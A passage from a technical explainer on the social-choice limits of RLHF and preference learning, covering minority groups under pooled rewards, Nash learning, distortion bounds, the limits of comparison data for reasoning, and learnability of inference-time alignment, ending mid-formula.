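The first term, averaged over all directions, depends only on the size of the reward's weights. For a person whose preferences point along a unit vector v, the second term is smallest when the weights also point along v. The best weights for a group therefore point along the sum of its members' vectors, so any change that everyone likes raises the reward.

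In the example, those weights would count helpfulness twice as much as harmlessness. The reward would then always match a unanimous preference but sometimes go against the majority's. It would score a response with helpfulness 0 and harmlessness 3 above one with helpfulness 1 and harmlessness 0, although two thirds of the labellers prefer the second. Such data could also be difficult to collect, since a language model's responses won't naturally differ equally in all directions.

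### Minorities and MaxMin-RLHF

Pooling everyone's comparisons also hurts small groups more than large ones. Suppose 20% of labellers belong to a group that prefers A to B 90% of the time, and the rest prefer A only 10% of the time. In the pooled data, A is preferred 26% of the time. If the base model is equally likely to answer A or B and λ = 0.5, the policy trained on the pooled reward answers A 11% of the time. The optimal policy for the minority would answer A 99% of the time, and the optimal policy for the majority 1%. Measured by each group's own RLHF objective, the pooled policy falls short of the group's optimal policy by 1.79 for the minority and 0.07 for the majority. For comparison, each group's rewards for A and B differ by 2.2.

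Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turn this into an impossibility theorem. For a reward that is linear in fixed features, they state that a group's loss is at least a constant times

ε(1 − η)/λ²

where η is the group's share of the labellers and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. With two groups, ε is simply the distance between their preference distributions. With more, it can be negative for a group that is not the most distinctive, and the bound is then empty.

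The printed formula overstates the loss when groups are similar. Its proof sketch bounds the loss by the squared distance between the pooled reward and the group's own, and for small differences the loss does shrink with the square of the difference. The qualitative conclusion that a small, distinctive group loses most still holds.

Chakraborty and colleagues trained Tulu2-7B, an open model, on comparisons by two simulated groups of users, with GPT-4 playing the users. The table shows how well a single reward model predicted each group's choices, and how often GPT-4, judging by that group's preferences, favoured the trained model's answers over the base model's:

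| Majority to minority | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

At 2:1 the reward model already predicted the minority's choices no better than a coin would.

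MaxMin-RLHF trains several reward models. It assigns each labeller to the model that best predicts their choices, refits the models, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It then trains a single policy, at each step improving the objective of the group that is currently worst off. In the two-response example, that policy would answer A half the time, regardless of the groups' sizes.

The win rates in the last row should be compared with the 1:1 row, because the groups behind them were of equal size. Compared with that row, the method gained 8 points for one group and 1.5 for the other. In the other two pairs of groups that the team tested, it gained between 0.8 and 2.9 points over 1:1 training. The tests used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

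The method also requires a developer to decide how one group's rewards compare with another's, because preference comparisons don't contain the information needed to identify the worst-off group. Adding 5 to every reward in the minority's model changes none of its predictions, but it makes the majority the worst-off group, so the policy would serve the majority alone. Even if the developer compared the groups' rewards soundly, a group of 1% would have as much influence as one of 99%.

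Keeping several rewards also makes it possible to represent the cycle. Each of the three people in it has a reward that fits their own preferences, and drawing one of the three rewards at random reproduces every 2-to-1 majority. Halpern and colleagues describe a method for fitting a small set of rewards that together match the observed preference rates, without first sorting labellers into groups.

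### Nash learning and majority cycles

Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no rival beats on average, needs no reward. Without a KL penalty, it is equivalent to a voting rule called a maximal lottery. In the symmetric three-person cycle, it chooses each response a third of the time. In Mishra's example, X beats Y by 10 percentage points, Y beats Z by 50 and Z beats X by 40. The lottery gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between the other two: 50% for X, 40% for Y and 10% for Z. Any rival policy breaks even against this mixture. A Bradley-Terry reward instead ranks Y highest, with a Borda score of 60%, so RLHF converges to always answering Y as λ approaches zero.

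These shares don't match popularity, since Y has the most first choices but X gets the largest share. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, Nash learning settles on a single response exactly when that response is a Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats every other response by majority. A policy that sometimes gave anything else would lose to one that always gave the winner. In one of their examples, the policy always gives the winner even though the winner's majorities are only 51%, 52% and 53%.

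They present mixtures as good for minorities and expect them to be common, because the chance of a Condorcet winner approaches zero as the number of responses, n, grows. With three labellers, it falls roughly as 1/√n. But like their result on cycles, this result assumes the Luce model and a fixed number of labellers. In the population behind those labellers, the response with the largest weight beats all the others, so Nash learning from the population's true preferences would give only that response.

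Nash learning satisfies several conditions that a fitted reward can fail. It never gives a response if everyone prefers some other one, because switching to the preferred response would win more comparisons. It is unaffected by exact copies of a response. It also gives only responses from the top majority set, the smallest set whose members each beat every response outside it. This last property can fail if the game uses some other function of the preference rate as its payoff. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) proves a necessary and sufficient condition on the function for the property to hold. A response in the top set may still get no probability. Liu and colleagues give an example with a cycle of four responses, where the policy splits evenly among three and never gives the fourth.

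These guarantees apply to the exact solution without a KL penalty. With a penalty, every response the base model can write keeps some probability. The preference model is also a network fitted to limited data, so its predicted preference rates may be wrong in ways these theorems don't account for.

Even the exact solution violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Without Z, the policy in Mishra's example would always answer X. Adding Z raises Y's probability from zero to 40%, even though nobody's preference between X and Y has changed.

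Near-duplicates can have the same effect. Suppose 50.5% of people prefer A to B, so the policy always answers A. Now add a paraphrase of A that beats A by 50.5% to 49.5% but loses to B by the same margin. The three answers form a cycle with equal margins, so B's probability jumps from zero to a third. The jump is just as large if the majorities are 50.0001%, so a closer paraphrase doesn't reduce it.

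Nash learning also takes no account of how strongly people feel. A response that 51% of people slightly prefer to each alternative gets all the probability, even if the other 49% find it harmful.

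## How much average satisfaction is lost when people disagree?

Because Nash learning ignores how strongly people feel, it can settle on a response that satisfies people less on average than another response. RLHF can do the same. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) worked out how large this loss can be and proved that no method can always avoid it if each person makes only one comparison, however many people take part.

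### Measuring the loss

In the model, each user has a utility u(y) between 0 and 1 for every response y to a prompt, and utilities can differ between users in any way. Each user's choices follow a separate Bradley-Terry model, with the same β for everyone. At β = log 99, or about 4.6, a user picks a response of utility 0 over one of utility 1 in 1% of comparisons.

The distortion of a method is the ratio

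best average utility within the KL budget / average utility of the method's policy

in the worst case over populations, base models and budgets, as the number of users goes to infinity. A distortion of 1 means that the method loses nothing, and a distortion of 2 means that it may deliver only half of what was possible. The numerator is what a developer could achieve by knowing everyone's utilities, under the same limit on KL divergence from the base model. Gölz and colleagues fix that limit in advance. If they had used the distance each method actually moved, a method that returned the base model unchanged would have had a perfect score.

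### Why some loss is unavoidable

Suppose β = 4.6 and users compare two responses, A and B. One group, 18.7% of users, values A at 1 and B at 0, while the other 81.3% value B at 0.1 and A at 0. The first group chooses A 99% of the time and the second group chooses it 39% of the time, so A wins half of all comparisons. A second population with the labels A and B swapped would produce the same data, but its best response is B instead of A.

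The better response has an average utility of 0.187 and the other has 0.081. Since the data don't show which is which, the best a method can do in the worst case is pick at random. This gives an average utility of 0.134, which is lower than the better response's by a factor of 1.39.

More responses make the loss larger. Suppose there are 100, one of which is worth 1 to the minority, while each of the other 99 is worth 0.1 to the majority. Every comparison is again a coin flip, and any of the 100 could be the special one. Whatever a method does, it gives at least one response a probability of 1% or less, and in the population where that response is the special one, it loses a factor of at least 2.27. As the number of responses grows and the majority's utility shrinks towards zero, the factor approaches

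(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is 2.34 at β = 4.6.

The loss occurs because the logistic function is curved. A utility difference of 1 moves a user's choice rate 49 percentage points away from 50%, but a difference of 0.1 moves it 11 points. Many people with weak preferences therefore outvote a few with strong ones by more than their utilities justify. If choice rates rose in proportion to utility differences, the win rates would show which response has the highest average utility. When β is small, the curve is nearly straight over the relevant range, and the bound is close to 1.

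The theorem applies to every method when each user makes one comparison. When users make two or more, it applies to methods that give a Condorcet loser (a response that loses to every other by majority) a probability of at most 1/m, where m is the number of responses. RLHF and Nash learning both meet this condition without a KL limit. To extend the proof to these methods, Gölz and colleagues raise the majority's utility slightly, so that the special response narrowly loses to all the others and can get a probability of at most 1/m.

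Other methods might avoid this limit by using patterns in each user's answers. In the example with 100 responses, a user who compares the special response with two others chooses it both times with probability 30.5% if the two answers are independent, compared with 25% for any other response. But more answers per user don't always help. For any fixed number of repeated comparisons per user, *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) constructs two populations that produce the same data but have opposite rankings by average utility.

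### What Nash learning and RLHF guarantee

Nash learning attains the minimum. The proof replaces the logistic curve with straight lines. To the right of zero, the curve lies below its tangent, whose slope is β/4. To the left, as far as a difference of −1, it lies below a chord with slope s = σ(β) − 1/2. It follows that, for any two responses,

P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2 ≤ (β/4) · u(y) − s · u(y′)

At β = 4.6 the two slopes are 1.15 and 0.49. The right-hand side is linear in the utilities, so the inequality also holds for averages over users and over the responses of two policies. Suppose the first policy is the one that Nash learning finds and the second is the best policy within the KL budget. No policy within the budget beats the Nash policy, so the left-hand side is at least zero. The best average utility is therefore at most β/(4s) times the Nash policy's, and this ratio equals the lower bound.

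The guarantee holds for every base model, KL budget and way of choosing which pairs to compare. The proof requires only that the set of allowed policies be closed and convex, so it also works with a limit on chi-squared divergence. When developers use a KL penalty instead of a fixed budget, the guarantee is relative to policies at least as close to the base model as the Nash policy is. This guarantee is weak if the penalty is so strong that the Nash policy barely differs from the base model.

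RLHF without a KL limit always gives the response with the highest Borda score, and DPO has the same optimum. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion is at least about β when β is large, twice the minimum, and never more than the square of the minimum. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, reduced that upper limit to twice the minimum. For several levels of noise, the two papers' formulas give:

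| Chance of choosing utility 0 over utility 1 | β | Minimum distortion, attained by Nash learning | RLHF or DPO without a KL limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.37 | 1.55 to 2.75 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 3.15 to 4.69 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 3.46 | 5.15 to 6.92 |
| 0.01% | 9.2 | 4.61 | 7.28 to 9.21 |

RLHF does worse because it may compare two responses mainly by how each does against a third. In the construction behind the lower figures, nearly all comparisons involve a response B. Response A ties with B and response C narrowly beats B, so C gets the highest reward. But A has about three times C's average utility at β = 4.6, and about 54% of users would choose A over C in a direct comparison.

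### Why noisy choices help

If people always chose the response with the higher utility, their comparisons would not show how strongly they felt. In that classical setting, with each person's utilities summing to 1, the distortion of the Borda and Copeland rules has no upper limit. The best deterministic rule is plurality, which counts only first choices, and its distortion grows with the square of the number of options.

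Alipour and Goyal show that noise reverses this order. They assume each person's noisy ranking follows the Luce model, with weights of exp(βu). Copeland then has the same upper limit as Borda, so a developer who replaces individual votes with the majority's choice still loses a factor of at most 4.69 at β = 4.6. Plurality can lose a factor of about 48 at the same β once there are 100 options.

The method that got round Arrow's theorem, giving each user a randomly chosen labeller's favourite, does even worse. Its distortion can be almost as large as the number of options. Suppose A is worth 0.01 to everyone and 99 other responses are worth nothing. At β = 4.6, a noisy labeller puts A first only 1.05% of the time, so the method delivers about 1/96 of the possible utility. In pairwise comparisons, A beats each of the others 51% of the time, so Borda would choose it with enough data.

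Alipour and Goyal also show that randomising can reduce distortion. For large β, any deterministic rule that uses only pairwise margins rounded to a fixed precision has a distortion of at least about 0.625β, while Nash learning, which can randomise over responses, achieves about 0.5β.

### A bad case for RLHF with a KL limit

A KL limit can make RLHF much worse because it may force a choice between responses whose rewards are inaccurate. This example adapts a construction by Gölz and colleagues to β = 4.6. Response C makes up 98% of the candidates that people compare, and A and B make up 1% each.

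| Response | Utility for 5% of users | Utility for 95% of users | Average utility | Fitted reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0.2 | 0.19 | −2.93 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | −2.81 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 0 |

In a direct comparison, 68% of users would choose A over B. But A and B are almost always compared with C, which nearly everyone in the large group prefers to both. B wins 5.9% of its comparisons with C, because of the small group, and A wins 4.8%. The fit therefore gives B a slightly higher reward than A.

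Without a KL limit this mistake would do no harm, since RLHF would always answer C. Now suppose the base model gives A and B equally often and almost never gives C. A KL budget of log 2, or 0.69 nats, is enough to put all the probability on either A or B, but C's probability must stay small. If C is rare enough, RLHF answers B nearly all the time, with an average utility of 0.05. The best policy within the budget answers A and achieves 0.19, which is 3.8 times as much. Nash learning would also choose A.

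In the original construction, the small group shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−β), and the loss grows as e^β/(10β). At β = 10, the loss is a factor of 220, while Nash learning loses at most a factor of 5.

These figures assume that the two candidates in each comparison are drawn independently from the same distribution. If some pairs appear more often than independent draws would produce, RLHF's distortion can be arbitrarily large at any β. Gölz and colleagues think this could be a problem for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' comparisons. It deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often, so its pairs are not independent draws.

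### The reply

As Gölz and colleagues note, the bad case depends on a large mismatch between the responses people compared and those the base model gives. They leave open what happens when both come from the same distribution. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, ICML 2026) answers that question for a version of RLHF that clips rewards to a fixed range.

They measure the mismatch by B, an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the base model. In what they call a representative regime of KL regularisation, the distortion is of order βB, up to logarithmic factors. If the two distributions match, the distortion is of order β, so RLHF is within a constant factor of the best possible method. They conclude that exponential loss results from the mismatch and is not inherent to RLHF.

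The example above shows how extreme the mismatch has to be. With the same users, rewards and KL budget, only the base model's probability of C changes in this table:

| Base probability of C | Log ratio for C | Average utility, RLHF | Best possible | Loss factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻³ | 7 | 0.250 | 0.270 | 1.08 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 14 | 0.159 | 0.204 | 1.28 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 46 | 0.079 | 0.190 | 2.4 |
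| 10⁻⁴⁰ | 92 | 0.055 | 0.190 | 3.5 |
| approaching 0 | unlimited | 0.050 | 0.190 | 3.8 |

C is the best response, and its reward is so much higher than B's that RLHF uses its budget on C whenever it can. RLHF uses most of its budget on the mistaken preference for B only when C is almost unobtainable. The proof by Gölz and colleagues sets C's base probability below e^(−2e^β), which is about 10⁻⁸⁶ at β = 4.6. The log ratio in their construction therefore grows exponentially with β, which is consistent with the bound of order βB.

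It is less clear how large B is in practice. Small differences between models add up over long responses. If two models differ by 0.1 nats per token on some 200-token answer, the log ratio for that answer is 20. A developer who collects comparisons on one model's answers and trains another could easily have a mismatch of this size, which would make βB 92 at β = 4.6. The bound is a worst case, though, and the actual loss could be far smaller, as in the table. A developer can reduce the mismatch by having people compare responses from the model about to be trained.

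### Serving groups differently

All the bounds so far compare a method with the best single policy for everyone. A chatbot that knows something about its users can do better than that policy. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example with two equally common types of user and two responses. Each type values a different response at 1 and the other at 0. Any single policy has an average utility of 1/2, but giving each type its preferred response achieves 1.

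If groups don't overlap, a developer can run Nash learning separately on each group. But a user may be a student, a programmer and a Spanish speaker at once, and can receive only one policy. Treating every combination of groups as a separate group is impractical, because 20 overlapping groups can produce over a million combinations.

Brodkey and colleagues instead keep a policy for each group. When a user compares two responses, the algorithm combines the policies for that user's groups, then updates those policies using the user's choice. The final policy depends on which groups a user belongs to. They prove that, with enough data, no group on average noticeably prefers any single policy within the KL budget to this final policy. By the same straight-line argument as before, each group's distortion relative to its best single policy is at most the minimum from Gölz and colleagues, which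 is 2.34 at β = 4.6.

The number of comparisons this takes grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the share of the population in the smallest group. It also depends on how the pairs are chosen. For m responses, it grows in proportion to m − 1 if each pair contains a response from the current policy and a random alternative, and to m(m − 1)/2 if the pairs are uniformly random. For 100 responses, those factors are 99 and 4,950.

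Groups whose members agree get a much better guarantee. Suppose a group's members would average 0.90 if each received their own favourite response, and 0.85 under the best single policy for the group. At β = 4.6, the loss from 0.85 is at most 1.34 times the 0.05 difference, so the group gets at least 0.78, apart from sampling error. The general bound would guarantee only 0.36. But if group membership is unrelated to preferences, no method can improve on the general bound.

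The evidence from actual people is limited but encouraging. Brodkey and colleagues used people's ratings of four coffees, simulated one comparison per person for training, and measured utility with held-out ratings. The average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning. Even 1.28 is a mild loss, but choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among a chatbot's possible answers.

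### Is average utility the right target?

Distortion measures how far average utility falls below its maximum, which not everyone would consider a failure. In the two-response example, the response with the highest average utility gives 18.7% of users everything they want and the other 81.3% nothing. Someone who values broad acceptability, which the Borda rule tends to favour, could reasonably prefer the other response. Gölz and colleagues regard high average utility as necessary but not sufficient for aligning a model with a diverse population.

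The usual defence of adding up utilities is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, use it to justify considering only weighted sums. Harsanyi proved that if society's preferences over risky prospects follow the axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is, then society must rank prospects by a weighted sum of individual utilities. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights, so giving everyone the same weight is a further assumption. One can also reject the premise that society should treat risk as an individual does, for instance because a lottery between two people may be fairer than always favouring one of them.

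A developer can also maximise average utility while guaranteeing each person or group a minimum. Suppose 20% of users value A at 1 and B at 0, while 80% value B at 0.2 and A at 0. Always answering A gives the highest average, 0.20, but leaves the majority with nothing. Guaranteeing the majority at least 0.1 means answering A half the time, which lowers the average to 0.18. Making the worst-off group as well off as possible means answering A one time in six, which gives both groups 0.167.

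Wojtowicz and colleagues show that maximising average utility under limits on harm is a standard optimisation problem if each person's utility is linear in fixed features of the response. One vector, which they call the model's impact, then describes its effect on everyone, and each person's welfare is the inner product of that vector with their own preferences. The problem is standard because the possible impacts form a convex set. Solving it requires knowing individual or group preferences, which pooled comparisons don't supply.

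### Can utilities be compared between people?

Averaging utilities makes sense only if a utility of 0.5 means the same for everyone. Gölz and colleagues assume this by giving everyone in their model the same β, and Brodkey and colleagues state the assumption explicitly. Choices depend only on β multiplied by the difference in utility, so no number of comparisons can separate how much a person cares from how consistently that person chooses. For example, a user who picks A over B 90% of the time could have a utility difference of 0.48 with β = 4.6, or of 1 with β = 2.2.

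Differences in β between users can change whether a method loses average utility. In the two-response example, 81.3% of users choose B over A 61% of the time. If β is 4.6 for everyone, these users value B at only 0.1, and A is the better response on average. But they would make the same choices if they valued B at 1 and had a β of 0.46, perhaps because they read the responses less carefully. B's average utility would then be 0.813 and A's would be 0.187, so a method that chose B would lose nothing.

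The ratio also depends on where zero is set on each person's utility scale. Adding 0.9 to the majority's utility for both responses leaves every choice unchanged and keeps all utilities between 0 and 1. The averages rise to 0.919 for A and 0.813 for B, so choosing B now loses a factor of 1.13 instead of 2.3, but the difference between the averages is still 0.106. Measuring loss by the difference would remove the dependence on the zero point, but not the dependence on the common β. It would also change which cases count as worst. In the construction behind the bound of 2.34, the ratio is highest as the majority's utility approaches zero, but the difference between the best response and the others also approaches zero there.

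## Would more or better comparisons remove the limits?

Comparisons can mislead training even when nobody disagrees. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) considers a single consistent judge who compares any two responses on request and never makes a mistake. Even if developers can request unlimited comparisons at any point in training, no method that uses only these comparisons can guarantee a nearly optimal model, because they show which response is better but not by how much.

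### Queries as voters

In this account of post-training, a language model contains a fixed set of m circuits, which are ways of answering that it learned in pretraining. For example, one circuit might answer directly and another might check each step. The model turns each query into an internal representation, and the representation determines which circuit answers. Post-training can change how the model represents queries and which circuit goes with each representation, but it can't add circuits.

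Comparisons would be enough if every query had its own representation, since the model could use the winning circuit for each query. But there are far more possible queries than representations, so many queries have to share a circuit. Choosing that circuit resembles an election in which the queries are voters and the circuits are candidates. Queries with the same representation form an electoral district, and training can redraw the districts within the network's limits.

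Suppose a model can't tell three queries apart and must use one circuit for all of them. These utilities are one version of an example by Zhao and colleagues:

| Circuit | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total utility | Borda points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

A circuit earns one Borda point on each query for every other circuit it beats. Circuit C has the highest total utility but isn't the best on any single query. RLHF chooses the circuit with the highest Borda score, A, which gives only 74% of C's total utility.

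No other use of the comparisons would reliably do better. If C were worth only 0.1 on each query, the judge would make the same choices, but A would be the best circuit, with a total of 2 to C's 0.3. A reward model that can tell the queries apart has the same problem.

### How large the loss can be

Zhao and colleagues prove that this problem affects every pretrained model and every training method that uses only comparisons. For each combination of model and method, there is a utility function for which the trained model's average utility is below the best attainable by a factor of order √m. The result holds when possible queries far outnumber both the circuits and the distinctions the network can learn to make.

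The proof builds such a utility function. For m = 100, it splits the queries at random into ten groups, and the judge ranks a different circuit first for each group. Because the split is random, the network can't learn to separate the groups, and each group makes up about a tenth of the queries that share any given representation. Whatever the training method does, it must give at least one of the ten top-ranked circuits a probability of 10% or less. The proof then sets the utilities so that, in the group where this circuit ranks first, its utility is almost 1 and every other circuit's is almost 0. In the other nine groups, every circuit has a utility of about 0.01. These utilities are consistent with all the judge's choices. Always using this circuit would give an average utility of 0.109, which is 5.7 times the trained model's maximum of about 0.019. With 10,000 circuits and 100 groups,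 the factor is about 51.

### Do noisy choices solve the problem?

If the judge's choices are noisy and follow the logistic Bradley-Terry model with a known β, the developer could learn every gap in utility by repeating each comparison many times, and then find the best routing.

Zhao and colleagues show that this depends on the exact form of the noise. In another version of the Bradley-Terry model, the judge picks a response of utility u₁ over one of utility u₂ with probability u₁/(u₁ + u₂), so choices depend only on the ratio of the utilities. Suppose circuit A has utility 1 and B has utility 0.1 on one query, while on another A has utility 0.001 and B has utility 0.01. The judge prefers A 91% of the time on the first query and B 91% of the time on the second. Across the two queries, the judge picks A and B equally often, although A is far better overall. In this version, the loss factor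 can be of order m, up to logarithmic terms. It is larger than √m partly because the theorem also allows some queries to matter much more than others.

Substituting u = e^r turns one version into the other, so no set of choices can distinguish them. The versions differ in whether a developer should add up r or e^r across queries, and noise solves the problem only if r is the right quantity to add. Zhao and colleagues also doubt that noise measures the strength of a preference in practice, particularly for reasoning problems.

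### Why comparisons may discourage backtracking

A model that often checks and corrects its reasoning resembles circuit C. It does well across many problems, but when a direct solution gets the right answer, the checking only makes the response longer. Zhao and colleagues argue that comparisons therefore discourage the habits that make reasoning models reliable.

Their experiments support parts of this argument. In a test with 25 questions, they inserted the word "not" after every 100 tokens of a model's reasoning. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 40% to 28%, while a reasoning model of the same size stayed at 56%. They also found that most of the backtracking by DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, corrected no error on ten problems they examined. If a model can't detect when backtracking is needed, training can only set how often it backtracks overall.

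For the main test, the team sampled answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash to 50 questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, and 50 from LiveBench, a broader benchmark. They paired correct answers that backtracked with correct answers that didn't, and used Gemini 2.0 Pro in place of a human labeller. Its preferences were:

| Instructions to the judge | MATH: direct / backtracking | LiveBench: direct / backtracking |
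| --- | --- | --- |
| Modelled on InstructGPT's | 78% / 22% | 52% / 41% |
| Minimal | 94% / 6% | 70% / 30% |

These pairs compare the shortest direct answer with the longest one that backtracks, so length explains some of the preference. When the pairs used the shortest answer of each kind, the direct answer still won 72% of the time on MATH and 56% on LiveBench under the InstructGPT-style instructions. Each benchmark had at most 50 pairs, so the LiveBench results under these instructions could be due to chance.

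Both answers in every pair were correct, so the test leaves out the problems that only backtracking solves. Even with those problems included, comparisons can favour the less accurate style. Suppose both styles solve 80% of problems, only backtracking solves another 10%, and neither solves the rest. Suppose also that the judge prefers the direct answer 78% of the time when both are right, always prefers a right answer to a wrong one, and picks at random when both are wrong. The direct style then wins 67% of comparisons, even though it solves 80% of problems and backtracking solves 90%.

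To get round this, Zhao and colleagues suggest having labellers declare a tie unless one response is significantly better. In the example, they would declare a tie whenever both answers are right or both are wrong, and backtracking would win every other comparison. This works only if a coarse judgement, such as right or wrong, captures what matters. A developer who already knows that backtracking is useful can also tell labellers not to penalise it, but can't give such instructions for useful strategies that nobody has identified.

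### How realistic is the routing model?

Zhao and colleagues base their routing model on evidence that post-training mostly reinforces what a model can already do. For example, reinforcement learning on a single problem can improve reasoning, and so can training on reasoning traces that contain mistakes. Researchers still disagree about whether post-training also creates new abilities, as the pass@k experiments showed. If it does, the set of circuits isn't fixed and the theorem doesn't directly apply.

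The basic failure arises whenever a model must treat queries alike and a choice that helps on some of them hurts on others, even without a fixed set of circuits. The routing model matters more for the size of the loss. Nobody has counted a language model's circuits in this sense, so we can't yet use √m to get a figure for any actual model.

The worst-case utility function is harder to defend as a description of real tasks. It assigns favourite circuits to queries at random, so no network could learn the pattern, and then places the strong preferences wherever the trained model does worst. Real queries have a lot of structure. A model can easily distinguish a request for a poem from a request for a proof, and comparisons can teach it to treat the two differently. The theorem is most relevant to differences that a model can't detect in advance, such as whether its first attempt at a proof will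 contain an error.

The ratio can also make the loss look larger than it is. With 100 circuits, the trained model in the proof loses 0.09 of average utility on a scale from 0 to 1. With 10,000 circuits, the factor is nine times larger, but the loss is only 0.01 because even the best routing achieves little. Larger losses are possible if some queries matter more than others. Suppose half of all queries favour A and half favour B, but the choice matters for only one half. Since the comparisons don't show which half that is, no method can do better in the worst case than picking at random, which gives 0.25 when 0.5 was possible.

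The theorem also covers only comparisons between responses to the same query. If the judge compared all three of A's answers in the table with all three of C's, C would win by 2.7 to 2. Comparing whole sets of answers can therefore provide information that comparing single answers does not, although people would find long sets hard to judge.

### Adding a few ratings

As a more general remedy, Zhao and colleagues propose combining comparisons with some cardinal feedback, such as ratings or flags on especially poor responses. They cite a voting rule called Acceptable Range Voting, which needs on the order of log² m ratings to reduce the loss to a constant factor.

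The squared logarithm comes from repeated binary search. On a given query, comparisons have already ranked the m responses, so the judge can rate the best one and then search down the ranking for the point where utility falls below half of that rating, which takes about log₂ m ratings. Further searches find where utility falls below a quarter, an eighth and so on down to 1/m, for about log₂ m searches in all. The developer then knows each utility to within a factor of two, except for responses worth less than 1/m of the best. If the developer treats those as worthless and chooses the routing with the highest estimated total, the result has at least a third of the best possible utility.

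The saving is large only if there are many circuits. For 100 circuits, the searches take up to 49 ratings per query, about half as many as rating every response would take. For a million circuits, they take about 400.

These counts apply to each query, not to the whole data set. A total on the order of log² m ratings couldn't be enough, because in the theorem's construction only one of √m groups has strong preferences, and finding it takes on the order of √m ratings. A developer would have to rate responses to a sample of queries and hope that the other queries are similar.

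The guarantee also requires accurate ratings on a scale where a given score means the same for a poem as for a proof. Zhao and colleagues leave open how to design and calibrate such ratings.

### When is a finite amount of feedback enough?

Actual feedback is limited, so it also matters whether any finite amount can be enough. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) answer this for a simplified version of best-of-N in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*. Every response is either good or bad, and the rule that separates them is unknown but belongs to a known class of rules. For almost every prompt, the base model gives a good response with probability at least γ. The learner sees some training prompts, each with N labeled responses. It must then pick a good response from N responses to a new prompt.

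With γ = 10%, 37 responses will include a good one about 98% of the time. The difficulty is recognising it. Hanneke and colleagues call a class of rules alignment learnable if some learner can make the chance of a bad choice as small as desired using finite numbers of responses and training prompts. For any given target, the same numbers must work for every rule in the class, every distribution of prompts and every base model that meets the condition on γ.

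Hanneke and colleagues prove that a class is learnable if and only if its alignment dimension is finite. The definition uses d pairs of responses, where both responses in a pair answer the same prompt and exactly one is good. There are 2^d ways to choose the good ones. If the class contains a rule for each of these ways, knowing the good response in some pairs reveals nothing about the others. The alignment dimension is the largest d for which some set of d pairs has this property.

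If the dimension is finite, the learner trains a comparator to predict which response in a pair is good, using only mixed pairs (one good response and one bad). For a new prompt, it compares every pair among the N responses and returns the response with the most wins. Suppose b of the responses are bad and the comparator makes no mistakes on mixed pairs. Each good response then beats all b bad ones, while a bad response can beat at most the other b − 1, so the response with the most wins must be good.

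If the dimension is infinite, there are always enough unrelated pairs that the training data cover only a small fraction of them. The candidates for a new prompt then usually all come from pairs the learner has never seen, and half of its choices are bad.

Picking a good response can be much easier than learning the whole rule for which responses are good. Suppose each prompt has two possible responses, and the first is always good while the second may be good or bad. No amount of feedback on other prompts shows whether the second response to a new prompt is good. But the learner can return the first response whenever it appears among the N candidates. If it doesn't appear and the candidates include a good response, the second response must be good. The alignment dimension in this example is zero.

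The theorem is proven, but it has little direct bearing on actual reward models because their alignment dimension is always finite. A network with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each can represent at most 2 to the power of 112 billion different rules, so its alignment dimension is at most 112 billion. Such a network can still fail if no setting of its parameters matches what people want, but the theorem assumes that some setting does.

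For actual models, how much feedback is enough matters more, and the bounds on that amount are far apart. With 37 candidates and a dimension of one billion, the proof shows that about 180,000 training prompts can be too few. It guarantees 95% accuracy only with about 2 × 10¹⁶ prompts, even if an unspecified constant in the formula is as small as 1. Hanneke and colleagues leave the optimal amount an open question.

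They also leave open the case of ordinary preference data, in which responses vary in quality and labellers must choose one even when both are good. Their learner uses only pairs with one good and one bad response, so it doesn't strictly need a label on each response. Comparisons would be enough if labellers declared a tie whenever both responses were good or both were bad.

### The RLHF trilemma

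A paper from a NeurIPS 2025 workshop makes a much broader claim about the amount of feedback. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose an "alignment trilemma", according to which no RLHF system can be representative, tractable and robust at once. They define the three properties as follows:

- Representative: the value that the learned reward assigns to a policy is within ε of its true average value to the population.
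- Tractable: the amounts of data and computation grow only polynomially with the size of the problem.
- Robust: the policy's average value stays above some minimum with a probability of at least 1 − δ when conditions change or someone attacks the system.

They claim to prove that achieving all of this for a population of n people takes at least on the order of

κ · 2^c / (ε² n δ)

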